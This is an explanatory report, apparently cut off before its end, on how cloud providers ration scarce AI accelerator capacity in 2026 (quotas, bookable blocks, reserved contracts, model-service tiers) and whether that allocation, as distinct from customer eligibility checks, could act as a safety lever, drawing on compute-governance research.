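# Whether cloud providers' allocation of scarce AI capacity can work as a safety lever

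## AI capacity, who sells it and why it is short

AI capacity is the computing power available for training or running AI models. Most organizations that use AI own little of it and rent it instead, mainly from cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over a network. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A group of smaller firms, the neoclouds, has grown alongside them and mainly rents out chips for AI work.

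In late 2026 customers want more capacity than these companies can supply, so the providers have to decide who gets it, how much and when. This allocation bears on AI safety because harmful projects use capacity as well as useful ones, and a provider that controls scarce capacity might be able to keep it from dangerous customers. Whether providers do this, or could, depends first on what they sell and where the shortage lies.

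### Machines and model usage

AI capacity is used for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by running thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs) together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request uses a small share of a few chips for seconds, but a popular service answers so many that it also needs a very large number of chips. Training a large model needs one big block of linked machines for a fixed period, while a provider can sell inference in small pieces to many customers at once.

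Customers can buy capacity in two forms. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), such as AWS's EC2, they rent raw machines and run their own software on them. With a model service, such as AWS's Bedrock, the provider runs the model, and customers send it requests through a programming interface (API), usually paying by the amount of text processed. Bedrock offers models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the volume of text passing through it grew nearly seventeenfold in a year, according to the third-quarter results that Amazon (2026) published on October 29.

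Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast that Bedrock, AWS's model service, could become as large as EC2, its machine rental service (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, a growing share of AWS's capacity will reach customers as answers from a model. That would give AWS more control over which models run on its capacity, because it chooses the models Bedrock offers, whereas EC2 customers choose what to run on the machines they rent.

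### From the chip maker to the end user

Nvidia makes the first allocation decision. When orders for its accelerators exceed output, it chooses which buyers to supply and when, within the limits of US export rules. Providers that design their own chips depend less on Nvidia. Amazon has so far rented out its Trainium accelerators only through AWS, but Jassy intends to offer them outside AWS at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会：加码支出，AI是“此生仅有的机遇”，零售业务被低估* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call.

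If the rack goes to AWS, AWS decides which data center to put it in and what to use it for. It can keep the rack for Amazon's own products, commit it to one large customer for years, add it to the pool of machines that customers rent at short notice, or run Bedrock on it.

If AWS uses the rack for Bedrock, AWS decides who may send requests and how many. If it rents the rack to an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the lab decides how to use it. The lab may train its next model on the rack or run its own model service there, with its own customers and limits. Many of those customers are businesses that build the model into a product. An insurer, for example, might build a claims chatbot and decide who may use it. Several contracts then separate the person using the chatbot from AWS, which owns the chips.

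A cloud provider directly chooses only some of the people who end up using its chips. In a podcast interview reported in 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), Jassy compared AI demand to a barbell. At one end are AI labs, which consume enormous amounts of computing. At the other are businesses that use AI to cut costs, for instance by automating customer service. The middle is the ordinary software that companies already run, which makes little use of AI so far. The labs are a few well-known firms. AWS divides its largest blocks of capacity among them and leaves them to screen the millions of people who use their models, except where the models run through a service such as Bedrock.

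### How short capacity is

On October 23, 2026, Jassy said on a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that AWS's capacity was sold out for 2026 and largely sold out for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 was sold out too. According to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026), this refers to "all the big chunks" of capacity. AWS always leaves some capacity for Bedrock and for on-demand use, meaning machines that customers rent without a long commitment. Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) also quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon "could invest a lot more" than the roughly $220 billion it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026.

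"Sold out" therefore describes the market for large blocks of accelerators. A company that wants tens of thousands of them next spring will struggle to get them from AWS, but a newcomer can still request a few machines for an afternoon, though it may not get them.

Jassy had a reason to describe demand in strong terms, since investors were worried about Amazon's spending and the company was about to report its results. The results did support his claim. AWS's sales rose 39.3% from a year earlier to $46 billion, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). On September 30, Amazon had a backlog of $578 billion in work that customers had contracted for but it had not yet delivered. Most of that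 was for AWS (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan*). The backlog equals about three years of AWS's sales at the current rate. One quarter earlier it was $496 billion (Chen, 2026, *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*).

Evidence from outside Amazon also suggests a shortage. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) relays complaints from engineers who have had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 machines on demand and who describe similar limits at other providers. Prices are firmer evidence than these anecdotes. An index of short-notice rents for Nvidia's B200 accelerator, which excludes the largest clouds, stood at $6.01 per chip-hour in mid-October, up about 40% from its January low of $4.29, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*.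 Rents for older accelerators were also holding up, which is unusual for hardware expected to lose value quickly.

Even Google, which designs its own accelerators and spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, has had to rent computing power from a competitor. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $920 million a month to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had merged in February with Musk's AI company xAI, whose models compete with Google's. The deal runs from October 2026 to June 2029, costs about $30 billion in total, and covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs along with other processors, memory and related components. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline gives the price in Singapore dollars, quotes a Google spokesperson calling the deal "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's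 AI agent platform for businesses. On November 28 Musk wrote that Google was interested in renting more but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Musk Says Google is Interested in Renting More Computing Capacity From SpaceX* (2026).

The price works out to roughly $11.50 per GPU for every hour of the month, nearly twice the October index for B200s. The comparison is loose because Google's payment also covers the other equipment and the chips may be a different model. Still, it suggests that Google was willing to pay a lot for a large block available within months.

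The deal also puts another company between the chips and their users. SpaceX chooses to rent the machines to Google, and Google chooses which of its own customers to serve with them. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, The Straits Times reported, so SpaceX keeps some control over the capacity after renting it out. Google also owns roughly 5% of SpaceX. Because Google is SpaceX's customer, competitor and shareholder, it is hard to tell from outside what would lead SpaceX to renew or end the deal.

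### Why supply cannot catch up quickly

Usable AI capacity requires a finished accelerator and a site with the power to run it. The accelerator consists of a processor and stacks of very fast memory, which a manufacturer joins in a delicate step called packaging. A shortage of any of these delays new capacity. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (June 2026) named memory and packaging as growing bottlenecks that were already affecting businesses' access to GPUs and the prices cloud providers charge.

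Amazon's own Trainium chips are scarce too. In the company's April 2026 shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that the second generation had largely sold out and that the third, which had only just started shipping, was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had reserved a significant part of the fourth, which was still about 18 months from general release.

At some sites, though, Amazon has chips but lacks the electricity to run them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarizes internal emails that Business Insider obtained. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth each month after that. Some of its US data centers didn't have enough power for the racks, so Amazon stored them in warehouses. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. An Amazon spokesperson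 called storing finished racks "best business practice".

Customers are short of chips with power, so the shortage persists even while billions of dollars' worth of chips sit idle. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center. It now pays earlier, and 龙 cites the explanation that it wants to secure hardware before competitors do. If so, buying early makes chips harder for everyone else to get without, for now, adding to the capacity AWS can rent out.

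Adding power is slow. AWS brought 3.9 gigawatts of new power capacity online in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, according to the shareholder letter. But 龙 reported that an Amazon executive told staff plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that the company was paying for housing for construction workers to live in for two or three years. In 2023, AWS assured Jassy that its capacity shortage would end before 2027, but it now expects demand to exceed supply that year.

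Long lead times make the shortage worse. Jassy said in the podcast interview that Amazon has to commit to a data center building about two years ahead, but can order servers just months ahead. Today's supply of powered space therefore depends on guesses made in 2024 about demand. Higher prices can discourage some customers, but a new substation can't be built within months. Until construction catches up or demand falls, someone has to decide which customers wait.

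### Eligibility, allocation and what a safety lever would be

Allocation is separate from eligibility, which is whether a provider may, and is willing to, serve a customer at all. A company under sanctions is ineligible, and so is a customer whose project breaks the provider's usage policy, its published list of forbidden uses. The provider should turn both away even if half its machines are idle. Allocation is the choice of which eligible customers come first when there is not enough capacity for everyone.

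Amazon's shareholder letter includes a clear example of allocation. Two large AWS customers asked to buy all of the 2026 capacity based on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Both were eligible, but Amazon turned them down. Jassy cited the needs of other customers, and nothing in the letter suggests that Amazon had doubts about how the two would use the capacity.

Customers may be unable to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. A startup told "no capacity available" may be at the back of a queue, or the provider may have misgivings that it prefers not to discuss. A provider can also mix the two decisions, for instance when it gives a new account a low limit because it does not yet know the customer. Judging claims about safety still requires separating them. A provider that turns away a sanctioned weapons lab is applying eligibility rules, which it would need even if capacity were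 plentiful. To credit allocation with a safety benefit, one has to show that the order of the queue or the size of each customer's share improved safety beyond what those rules achieved.

Allocation works as a safety lever if it changes who can do harm, or how easily, without placing an unacceptable burden on everyone else. Whether a refusal makes harm harder depends on what the customer can get elsewhere. A customer who is refused machines by AWS on Monday and rents the same number from a neocloud on Tuesday is delayed by a day. If the search takes six months, or the customer has to make do with a tenth of the chips, the refusal may have made harm harder, provided the harmful project needed that many chips or had to be done quickly.

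Other customers want every reserved block and every place in the queue, and a provider that puts a customer at the back for looking suspicious will sometimes delay one who was never a threat. How many such mistakes are acceptable depends on how bad the prevented harm would have been, and two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the number.

The shortage does not pass this test by itself. It has closed AWS's large blocks of capacity for 2026 to all latecomers, whether they are a cancer institute or a group that wants to build cyberweapons, and either can still apply for on-demand machines. Allocation can work as a safety lever only if the provider can tell the two apart and is willing to use that information when deciding their places in the queue.

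## How providers decide who gets capacity

Cloud providers ration AI capacity mostly through account limits, prices and queues, which software applies automatically. Employees get involved when a customer wants a very large amount or a multi-year contract. Because providers combine several of these methods, a shortage can shut out one customer while another doesn't notice it.

### Account quotas

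A quota is the most capacity an account may use at once or over a set period, and it is usually the first limit a new customer faces. AWS gives every account default quotas, most of them separate for each region, but a new or little-used account may start below the default. Customers can request an increase, which AWS's support team can approve, deny or grant in part. An increase may take a couple of days.

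AWS learns little about the customer from the request. According to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, the customer chooses a region and a family of machines, then asks for a number of virtual processors, the unit AWS uses for these quotas. A machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators uses 192 of them. The customer can also describe the use case, and AWS suggests listing the machine types and explaining whether they will run in parallel. These details help AWS plan capacity but reveal much less about the customer's intent. A customer could truthfully write "fine-tuning a language model" (training a finished model further) whether the model is meant to answer insurance questions or to write malware.

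Often no employee reads requests for higher quotas. AWS frequently approves small increases automatically, while larger ones may go to support staff, according to its engineering advice page *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*, which gives no threshold between the two. In November 2025, AWS also introduced a feature that adjusts quotas automatically as a customer's usage changes (AWS, 2025). For the services it covers, an account with steadily growing usage can get a higher limit without asking.

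An approved quota permits a customer to use GPU machines but does not guarantee that any are available. A customer with a quota for ten gets none if the region has none free, and providers use other methods to decide who gets the free ones.

### On-demand and spot machines

Providers allocate on-demand machines first come, first served. If the account has enough quota and the region has a suitable machine free, the provider starts it. Otherwise, the customer gets an error and can try again. Customers who already have machines keep them for as long as they pay, so shortages affect new requests. This gives customers a reason to hold on to machines they aren't using, which makes the shortage worse. Retrying often also helps, so a script that asks every few seconds will usually get a machine before a person who checks twice a day. The engineers in InfoQ's account who struggled to get ordinary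 EC2 machines were competing for on-demand capacity.

Spot machines are spare capacity that the provider rents out at a discount but can take back at short notice. They suit work that can stop and resume, such as a training run that saves its progress regularly. When customers paying higher rates need the machines, spot users lose theirs first, even in the middle of a job. Google can steer spot customers towards machine types that it expects to reclaim less often, according to Okoone, a consultancy that summarized Google's guidance on scarce capacity. Neither kind of rental requires the customer to talk to the provider again. The provider knows what it learned when the customer opened the account and what kind of machine the customer wants now.

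### Bookable blocks and queues

On-demand rental works badly for a team that needs 100 machines to start together on a given day. AWS and Google therefore let customers book accelerators in advance.

AWS calls its version Capacity Blocks. The customer searches for a type and number of machines over a range of dates, and AWS offers what it has. A block can start within 30 minutes or be booked up to eight weeks ahead, and it can contain up to 64 machines, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. One organization can hold up to 256 machines in blocks on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine. A block can last up to six months, AWS wrote in a blog post on scientific computing.

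AWS allocates Capacity Blocks by price and prepayment. Its *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that the price depends on supply and demand at the time of purchase, and that customers pay in full up front. If the payment fails, AWS releases the block for others to buy. Customers can't cancel, which discourages them from booking machines they may not need. Once they have paid, they keep the block until its last day, when AWS starts shutting the machines down at 11:00 UTC.

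Machines in a block don't count against the customer's on-demand quota, so a customer with a low quota may get many more machines by prepaying than by asking support for an increase. The booking steps AWS describes don't include saying what the machines are for.

Google's counterpart is the Dynamic Workload Scheduler, which has two modes. In calendar mode, customers can see which GPUs are free over the next 60 days, or which TPUs over the next 120, and then submit a request with the machine type, number, location and dates. Bookings can last from one to 90 days. According to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, Google reviews each request "within a minute", and the only listed reason for failure is too few machines at the location. The review therefore appears to check only whether enough machines are available.

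One request can cover up to 80 GPU machines or 1,024 TPU chips and requires no GPU or TPU quota. Eighty machines with eight GPUs each, booked for the full 90 days, would supply about 1.4 million GPU-hours. That would cost over $8 million at the mid-October index price for Nvidia's B200, so price is a real barrier even when review doesn't stop the customer.

Google doesn't open calendar mode to everyone. Customers who can't use it may be ineligible and should contact their account team or sales, according to Google Cloud's *Create a future reservation request in calendar mode*, which gives no eligibility criteria. A customer's payment record would be an obvious criterion, because Google only starts charging when the reserved machines become available.

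By contrast, Google Cloud typically takes five days to review a request for an ordinary future reservation. That is long enough for an employee to check the customer as well as the available capacity, though Google doesn't explain what the review covers. Customers who want TPUs for a year or longer can reserve them at a discount if they make a spending commitment, according to Google Cloud's *About Cloud TPU reservations*.

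In flex-start, the scheduler's second mode, customers queue for machines that aren't free yet. A request for a single machine can wait up to two hours before it fails, while one for a group stays open until Google fills it or the customer cancels. Machines start within two minutes of becoming available and run for at most seven days, according to Google Cloud. A customer can ask for a whole group to start together, but then has to wait until enough machines are free at once, so large requests probably take longer to fill.

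In flex-start mode, unlike in calendar mode, the customer needs enough quota. If the quota is too low when the wait ends, a request for a single machine fails. Google's flex-start documentation doesn't explain how competing requests are ranked, so waiting longer improves a customer's chances but doesn't guarantee a place ahead of later arrivals. Newer versions of Google's managed service for Spark, a data-processing program, use the queue by default for GPU jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Use Dynamic Workload Scheduler*, a request that would otherwise fail during a regional shortage now waits instead.

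### Multi-year reservations and provisioned throughput

Customers reserve the biggest blocks of capacity by contract rather than through these booking systems. The contracts often run for years and are sometimes signed before the hardware exists, as with the fourth generation of Amazon's Trainium chips. A customer improves its position by committing early, for longer or to a larger amount, but the provider's managers still choose among the offers. Amazon, for example, refused to sell two customers all of its 2026 Graviton capacity, and a higher bid would not necessarily have changed that decision.

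AI labs also sell long commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Guaranteed Capacity, which lets businesses commit for one, two or three years and gives larger discounts for longer terms. Quartz (2026) reported that it is available until the current allocation sells out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep enough capacity for its own products, including ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex. OpenAI therefore decides how to divide a limited supply between its own products and its outside customers.

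Provisioned throughput is a smaller commitment of the same sort. The customer buys a set rate of use of one model instead of a number of machines. In OpenAI's version, the Reserved Tier, a customer might reserve $2 worth of use per minute. If it uses $2.75 worth in one minute, it pays the normal rate for the extra 75 cents. Using the full $2 around the clock would cost about $86,000 a month at list price. The reserved capacity is available "even during periods of peak demand", according to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, and is added to the customer's usual limits. OpenAI sells it to enterprise customers through its sales team, so at least one employee deals with each buyer.

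### Tiers and limits in model services

Most customers of a model service have no reserved capacity. Their requests compete for the same chips, and the provider decides which to answer first when too many arrive. Mistral AI's *Priority Tier* describes the usual method. Under heavy load, the company sends priority customers' requests through a separate queue ahead of standard traffic. A request gets this treatment only if the customer has a priority entitlement and is within its priority limits, and if priority capacity is available for that model and region.

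Anthropic similarly answers priority requests before all others and handles standard requests on a "best-effort" basis, according to its *Service tiers*. Existing priority customers committed to a set amount for one to 12 months, but Anthropic no longer sells this tier. It now directs customers who want committed capacity to its sales team.

OpenAI also sells speed without a commitment. Customers can choose Fast mode for individual requests and pay as they go, with consistent speed even at peak times, according to *Přednostní zpracování pro zákazníky API*, the Czech edition of OpenAI's page on priority processing. Its Flex option charges less in exchange for slower answers and what OpenAI calls "occasional resource unavailability". Batch processing is for large jobs that can wait. Flex and batch processing both let the provider delay work until demand falls, so their users feel a shortage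 first.

In every tier, model services also limit how many tokens (short fragments of text) a customer can process per minute and how much the customer can spend per month. OpenAI raises these limits automatically as a customer buys credit. After $5 in total purchases, a customer can process a million tokens per minute on Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and spend $500 a month. After $500, it can process 40 million per minute and spend $200,000 a month, according to OpenAI's *Rate limits*. That monthly spending limit is 400 times the total purchases required to reach it.

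OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing?* describes "trust tiers" based on usage and payment history. A good record shows only that a customer pays its bills and perhaps that OpenAI has not yet caught it doing something forbidden, so a patient attacker could build one by spending $500.

Anthropic relies more on time and behavior. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organizations may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic raises as they build a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. No deposit or purchase moves a customer up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. A customer can request more once it uses at least half of its current limit. Customers therefore have a harder time buying their way up than they do in OpenAI's system. But Anthropic also assigns tiers automatically, and its highest standard tier has the same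 $200,000 monthly limit.

Both companies say they set limits partly to prevent abuse, though OpenAI's example is a malicious user who floods the service with requests and slows it down for others. A limit on volume works well against flooding but offers less protection against someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

Providers may also refuse requests when a customer's use grows suddenly. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes about two and a half hours. Anthropic has a similar rule, based on each customer's recent peak. These rules protect the service from surges and slow down anyone who has just stolen an account and wants to use it heavily.

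A customer's tier at OpenAI determines how much of an available model they can use. Reaching a higher tier doesn't give access to every model, because some have their own eligibility requirements.

The table compares the instruments. Unlike the machine rentals, a model service also requires the provider's systems to process the text of each request.

| Instrument | What decides the order | What the provider learns | Who loses out first |
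|---|---|---|---|
| Account quota | Account age and past use; staff discretion for large increases | Machine family, amount, region, a short description of the use | New and little-used accounts |
| On-demand machines | Time of request, within quota | Account and payment details, machine type | Whoever asks after the pool is empty |
| Spot machines | Availability of spare capacity | The same as for on-demand machines | Current spot users, whose machines the provider takes back |
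| AWS Capacity Blocks | Price, prepayment and time of booking | Machine type, number and dates | Late bookers and customers who can't pay up front |
| Google calendar mode | Time of booking, among eligible customers | Machine type, number, location and dates | Late bookers |
| Google flex-start | Waiting time and quota; ranking unpublished | Machine type, number and longest running time | Customers whose wait runs out |
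| Multi-year reserved capacity | Length and size of commitment, timing, staff discretion | The company's identity, its forecast needs and whatever else comes up in negotiations | Latecomers; contract holders only in a severe shortfall |
| Provisioned throughput | Size of the advance purchase, through sales staff | The company's identity, chosen model and expected volume | Use above the reserved amount |
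| Priority tier or fast mode | Higher price or an existing commitment | Payment and usage history | Requests above the customer's priority limit |
| Standard tier | Usage limits that rise with spending or account history | Payment and usage history | New accounts and sudden increases |
| Flexible and batch tiers | Lower price in exchange for waiting | Payment and usage history | Their own users, before those of other tiers |

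### What a capacity contract promises

A customer that has reserved capacity may still have no firm right to receive it. In *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, the law firm Morgan Lewis warns customers that a commitment to provide capacity is different from a guarantee. A provider that guarantees capacity must deliver it or face the consequences set out in the contract. Many agreements instead require "commercially reasonable efforts", which roughly means that the provider must try as hard as a sensible business would. If it tries and fails, it may not have broken the contract.

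The same agreements often let the provider move capacity between customers and serve some workloads before others. A customer that loses out in a shortage may have little recourse. The customer's obligations tend to be firmer than the provider's, since many contracts penalize customers for using less than they committed to.

Other clauses may let the provider retire a type of machine, move a customer's work to different hardware or substitute capacity in another region. A force majeure clause excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Providers signing contracts in 2026 know that chips and power are short, and Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* advises customers to ensure that such clauses don't excuse foreseeable shortages.

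Morgan Lewis describes cloud agreements in general, but the largest customers negotiate their own, which rarely become public. A lab that rents tens of thousands of accelerators can probably demand better protection than a startup that accepts standard terms. Even so, a seller's ability to keep its promises depends on its own supply. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Quartz, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned colleagues that the company might fail to meet its obligations under later computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI disputed this account. If a lab lost capacity for this reason, customers who had bought guaranteed use of its models might also run short.

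Promises about model services can also be weak. Anthropic's priority tier "targets" 99.5% uptime, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A target alone doesn't entitle customers to compensation if the service misses it.

Cloud agreements commonly also let the provider suspend an account for reasons such as unpaid bills, a security threat or a breach of the usage policy. Suspension cuts the customer off from capacity it already has, and the provider needs grounds that relate to the customer. An allocation clause may let the provider move capacity to someone else without such grounds. A provider with vague suspicions about a customer could therefore find it easier to supply less capacity than the customer hoped for, without making an accusation. If the provider did this, the customer would have little chance to challenge a mistaken suspicion.

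Some contracts, such as Google's with SpaceX, let either side end them by giving notice, so the provider can withdraw capacity without proving that the customer broke any rule.

### An example with 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a provider has 1,000 accelerators. Three AI labs hold 700 of them under long contracts. Another 200 run models for businesses that have bought provisioned throughput, and the remaining 100 are for on-demand customers.

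One afternoon the on-demand customers want 180 accelerators. The provider's software starts machines as requests arrive until all 100 available to them are in use, and requests for the other 80 fail. Total demand is 1,080, so the provider is short by only about 7%. But on-demand customers don't get 44% of what they asked for, while the labs and the businesses with provisioned throughput are unaffected.

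Idle accelerators could reduce the shortage. If the labs are using only 600 of their 700 accelerators and their contracts allow it, the provider can rent out the other 100 as spot capacity. That would cover all 80 that on-demand customers couldn't get. When the labs want the accelerators back, the spot customers have to stop using them.

Suppose a more serious failure, such as a power fault, takes out 150 accelerators. Closing the on-demand pool covers 100 of them, so the provider must take the other 50 from customers who paid for assurance. If it has given all of them firm guarantees, it must break at least one. If it has promised some of them only commercially reasonable efforts, it can choose which of those to cut, and it may well spare its largest customer. Managers would make this choice, whereas on the ordinary busy afternoon nobody chose which customers went without capacity.

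The provider's employees can review the labs during negotiations, before signing and at each renewal. With only three labs, the provider can learn a lot about each one. It knows much less about the people who use the labs' models, because the labs set those customers' limits themselves. Sales staff can question businesses before selling them provisioned throughput, but a business can later change how it uses the model without asking for more capacity.

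A provider's employees are likely to look at an on-demand customer's account when the customer opens it, since the provider may check identity then, and when the customer requests a quota increase large enough to need a person's review. After that, an employee would need some reason to look at the account.

A customer who wants 16 accelerators for a harmful project can open an account and ask for a higher quota, which the provider might approve automatically. If the customer's request for machines fails, it fails only because it arrived too late, and the customer can try again a minute later. An employee may never have looked at the customer.

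If the same customer wants 400 accelerators, it can't get them on demand from this provider. It has to wait for a contract to expire and then negotiate, which gives the provider a chance to ask what the machines are for. The customer could instead look for a bookable block of that size at AWS, or at Google if the customer is eligible for calendar mode, and neither company's booking steps include that question.

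## The case that allocation can serve safety

When a customer asks for 400 accelerators during a shortage, the provider must choose between that customer and others who want them. People who think allocation can serve safety want the provider to find out, before choosing, who the customer is and what the machines are for. Their case comes mostly from research published in 2023 and 2024 on governing AI through computing power, much of it by overlapping groups of authors connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford. These authors wrote mainly for governments, and a good part of what they propose concerns who is eligible for computing power rather than how providers allocate it among eligible customers.

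### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared computing power with data, algorithms and finished models. Anyone who obtains one of those three can copy it, and the original owner can't take the copies back. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. Large clusters are also hard to hide, their output is easy to measure, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

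The paper argues that control over computing power helps in three ways. It makes it easier to see who is developing advanced AI. It allows allocation, which here means steering resources towards some projects and away from others. It also helps with enforcement, because a regulator can have a rule-breaker's access restricted.

Several of the paper's allocation ideas would give capacity to useful projects. A government could subsidize inference for people who defend computer networks, for example, or provide machines for public health research. The authors note that nonprofit and academic projects often struggle to outbid richer buyers. They also have a safety reason for favoring defenders. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability, so dangerous capabilities will eventually run on hardware that nobody can realistically control. Defenders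 would do well to use the large, controllable clusters before that happens.

A more drastic idea in the paper is a government "compute reserve". A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell or rent them out at a pace it chose. It might, for instance, fill only half of each order and hold the rest for six months. It could also block buyers it had not vetted from getting large numbers of chips. The authors warn that a reserve would cost a lot, push up prices and give the officials in charge a great deal of power.

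They also call allocation "a blunt tool for public policy". It works only if someone knows in advance which projects will do harm, and many customers do a mix of useful, harmless and harmful things. They would therefore reserve such controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) added in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, a shorter version of the argument, that "some things are better ungoverned".

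### What renting adds

A seller who ships a chip abroad can't recall it or control what the buyer does with it. A cloud provider keeps the chip and can stop serving the customer at any time. Egan and Heim (2023) built their proposal on this difference in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to adopt a know-your-customer (KYC) rule requiring cloud providers to check customers who use very large amounts of computing power, much as banks check account holders. A ban on exporting chips to a country affects everyone there, whereas a provider can rent a few machines to a harmless customer and refuse a military laboratory that wants thousands.

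The burden would fall on few customers. In a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim estimated that probably fewer than 30 organizations worldwide were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. The number must be much higher now, but customers of that size are still a tiny share of those who rent machines.

Egan and Heim thought providers would know about these customers beforehand, partly because of the shortage. GPUs were so scarce that anyone who wanted thousands had to ask in advance, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually went through sales staff, so the provider could do its checks then.

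That is less true now that customers can book large blocks without going through sales staff. A customer that booked its limit of 2,048 GPUs through AWS's Capacity Blocks, all of them Nvidia H100s, and ran them for six months at about a third of their peak speed would perform roughly 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure training. That is about half the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, and about half the starting threshold Egan and Heim suggested.

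### The four roles of a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play in AI regulation. They could protect models and data from theft (securer), record how much computing power each customer uses (record keeper), check customers' identities and whether their use matches what they reported (verifier), and restrict customers who break the rules (enforcer).

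Only the enforcer's role directly involves allocation. An enforcer can cut a customer off, which is a decision about eligibility, but it can also slow the customer's access or reduce its share while a question is unresolved. The authors point out that providers can already "ration or cut off" access. They found no formal rules on who may use computing power at a given scale, no channels between providers and regulators, and no clear division of authority between government and industry.

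The table sorts the main proposals in the three works into eligibility and allocation.

| Proposal | Source | Eligibility or allocation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks above a size threshold | Egan and Heim | Eligibility | A customer who fails gets nothing, even if machines are idle |
| Cutting off a customer who breaks the rules | Heim and colleagues | Eligibility | The provider would do this without a shortage |
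| Protecting models and data | Heim and colleagues | Neither | It makes existing customers safer |
| Keeping records and verifying use | Heim and colleagues | Neither directly | It supplies information for both decisions |
| Slowing or reducing access during a review | Heim and colleagues | Allocation | The customer gets less capacity, or gets it later |
| Subsidized capacity for defensive work | Sastry and colleagues | Allocation | It moves capacity towards chosen projects |
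| Government compute reserve | Sastry and colleagues | Both | It controls the flow of chips and can block unvetted buyers |

The best-developed proposals are therefore about eligibility. They still matter for allocation, because a provider can use what it learns from checking customers to decide who gets capacity first.

### The argument since 2025

Later writers have mostly kept the KYC checks but changed their purpose or scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could stop all training above a set amount of computing power, using KYC checks, chip tracking and limits built into hardware. A provider in such a system would have little discretion over the largest projects. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes US legislation that combines KYC checks with measures on data portability and foreign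 ownership.

In spring 2026, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that know-your-customer (KYC) checks would formalize what providers already do in some cases. The article, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. This is good evidence that informal knowledge of customers isn't enough, but it concerns a customer's eligibility and doesn't show that changing the order in which customers get capacity would have helped.

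Restrictions on remote access also change what the authorities have to watch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that blocking a shipment takes one decision, whereas a customer's use of rented chips builds up over months. A cloud provider can track that use more easily than a customs officer can.

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 focused on training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says monitoring inference will also become more useful if models become more capable by using more computing power to answer each request, but it warns of major hurdles, including privacy. Inference customers are harder to vet because they send huge numbers of small requests, often from software, whereas a company training a large model signs up for one long job. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes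 that oversight through cloud providers is necessary but insufficient, partly because people can download open-weight models and run them elsewhere.

### What a refusal costs the provider

Egan and Heim used the shortage to explain why providers notice large orders. The shortage also makes it cheaper to turn a customer away.

Suppose a provider rents out a GPU for $4 an hour and pays $0.50 an hour for electricity and other running costs. The provider has already paid for the GPU, so that cost is the same whoever rents it. Each hour of rental leaves $3.50 after running costs.

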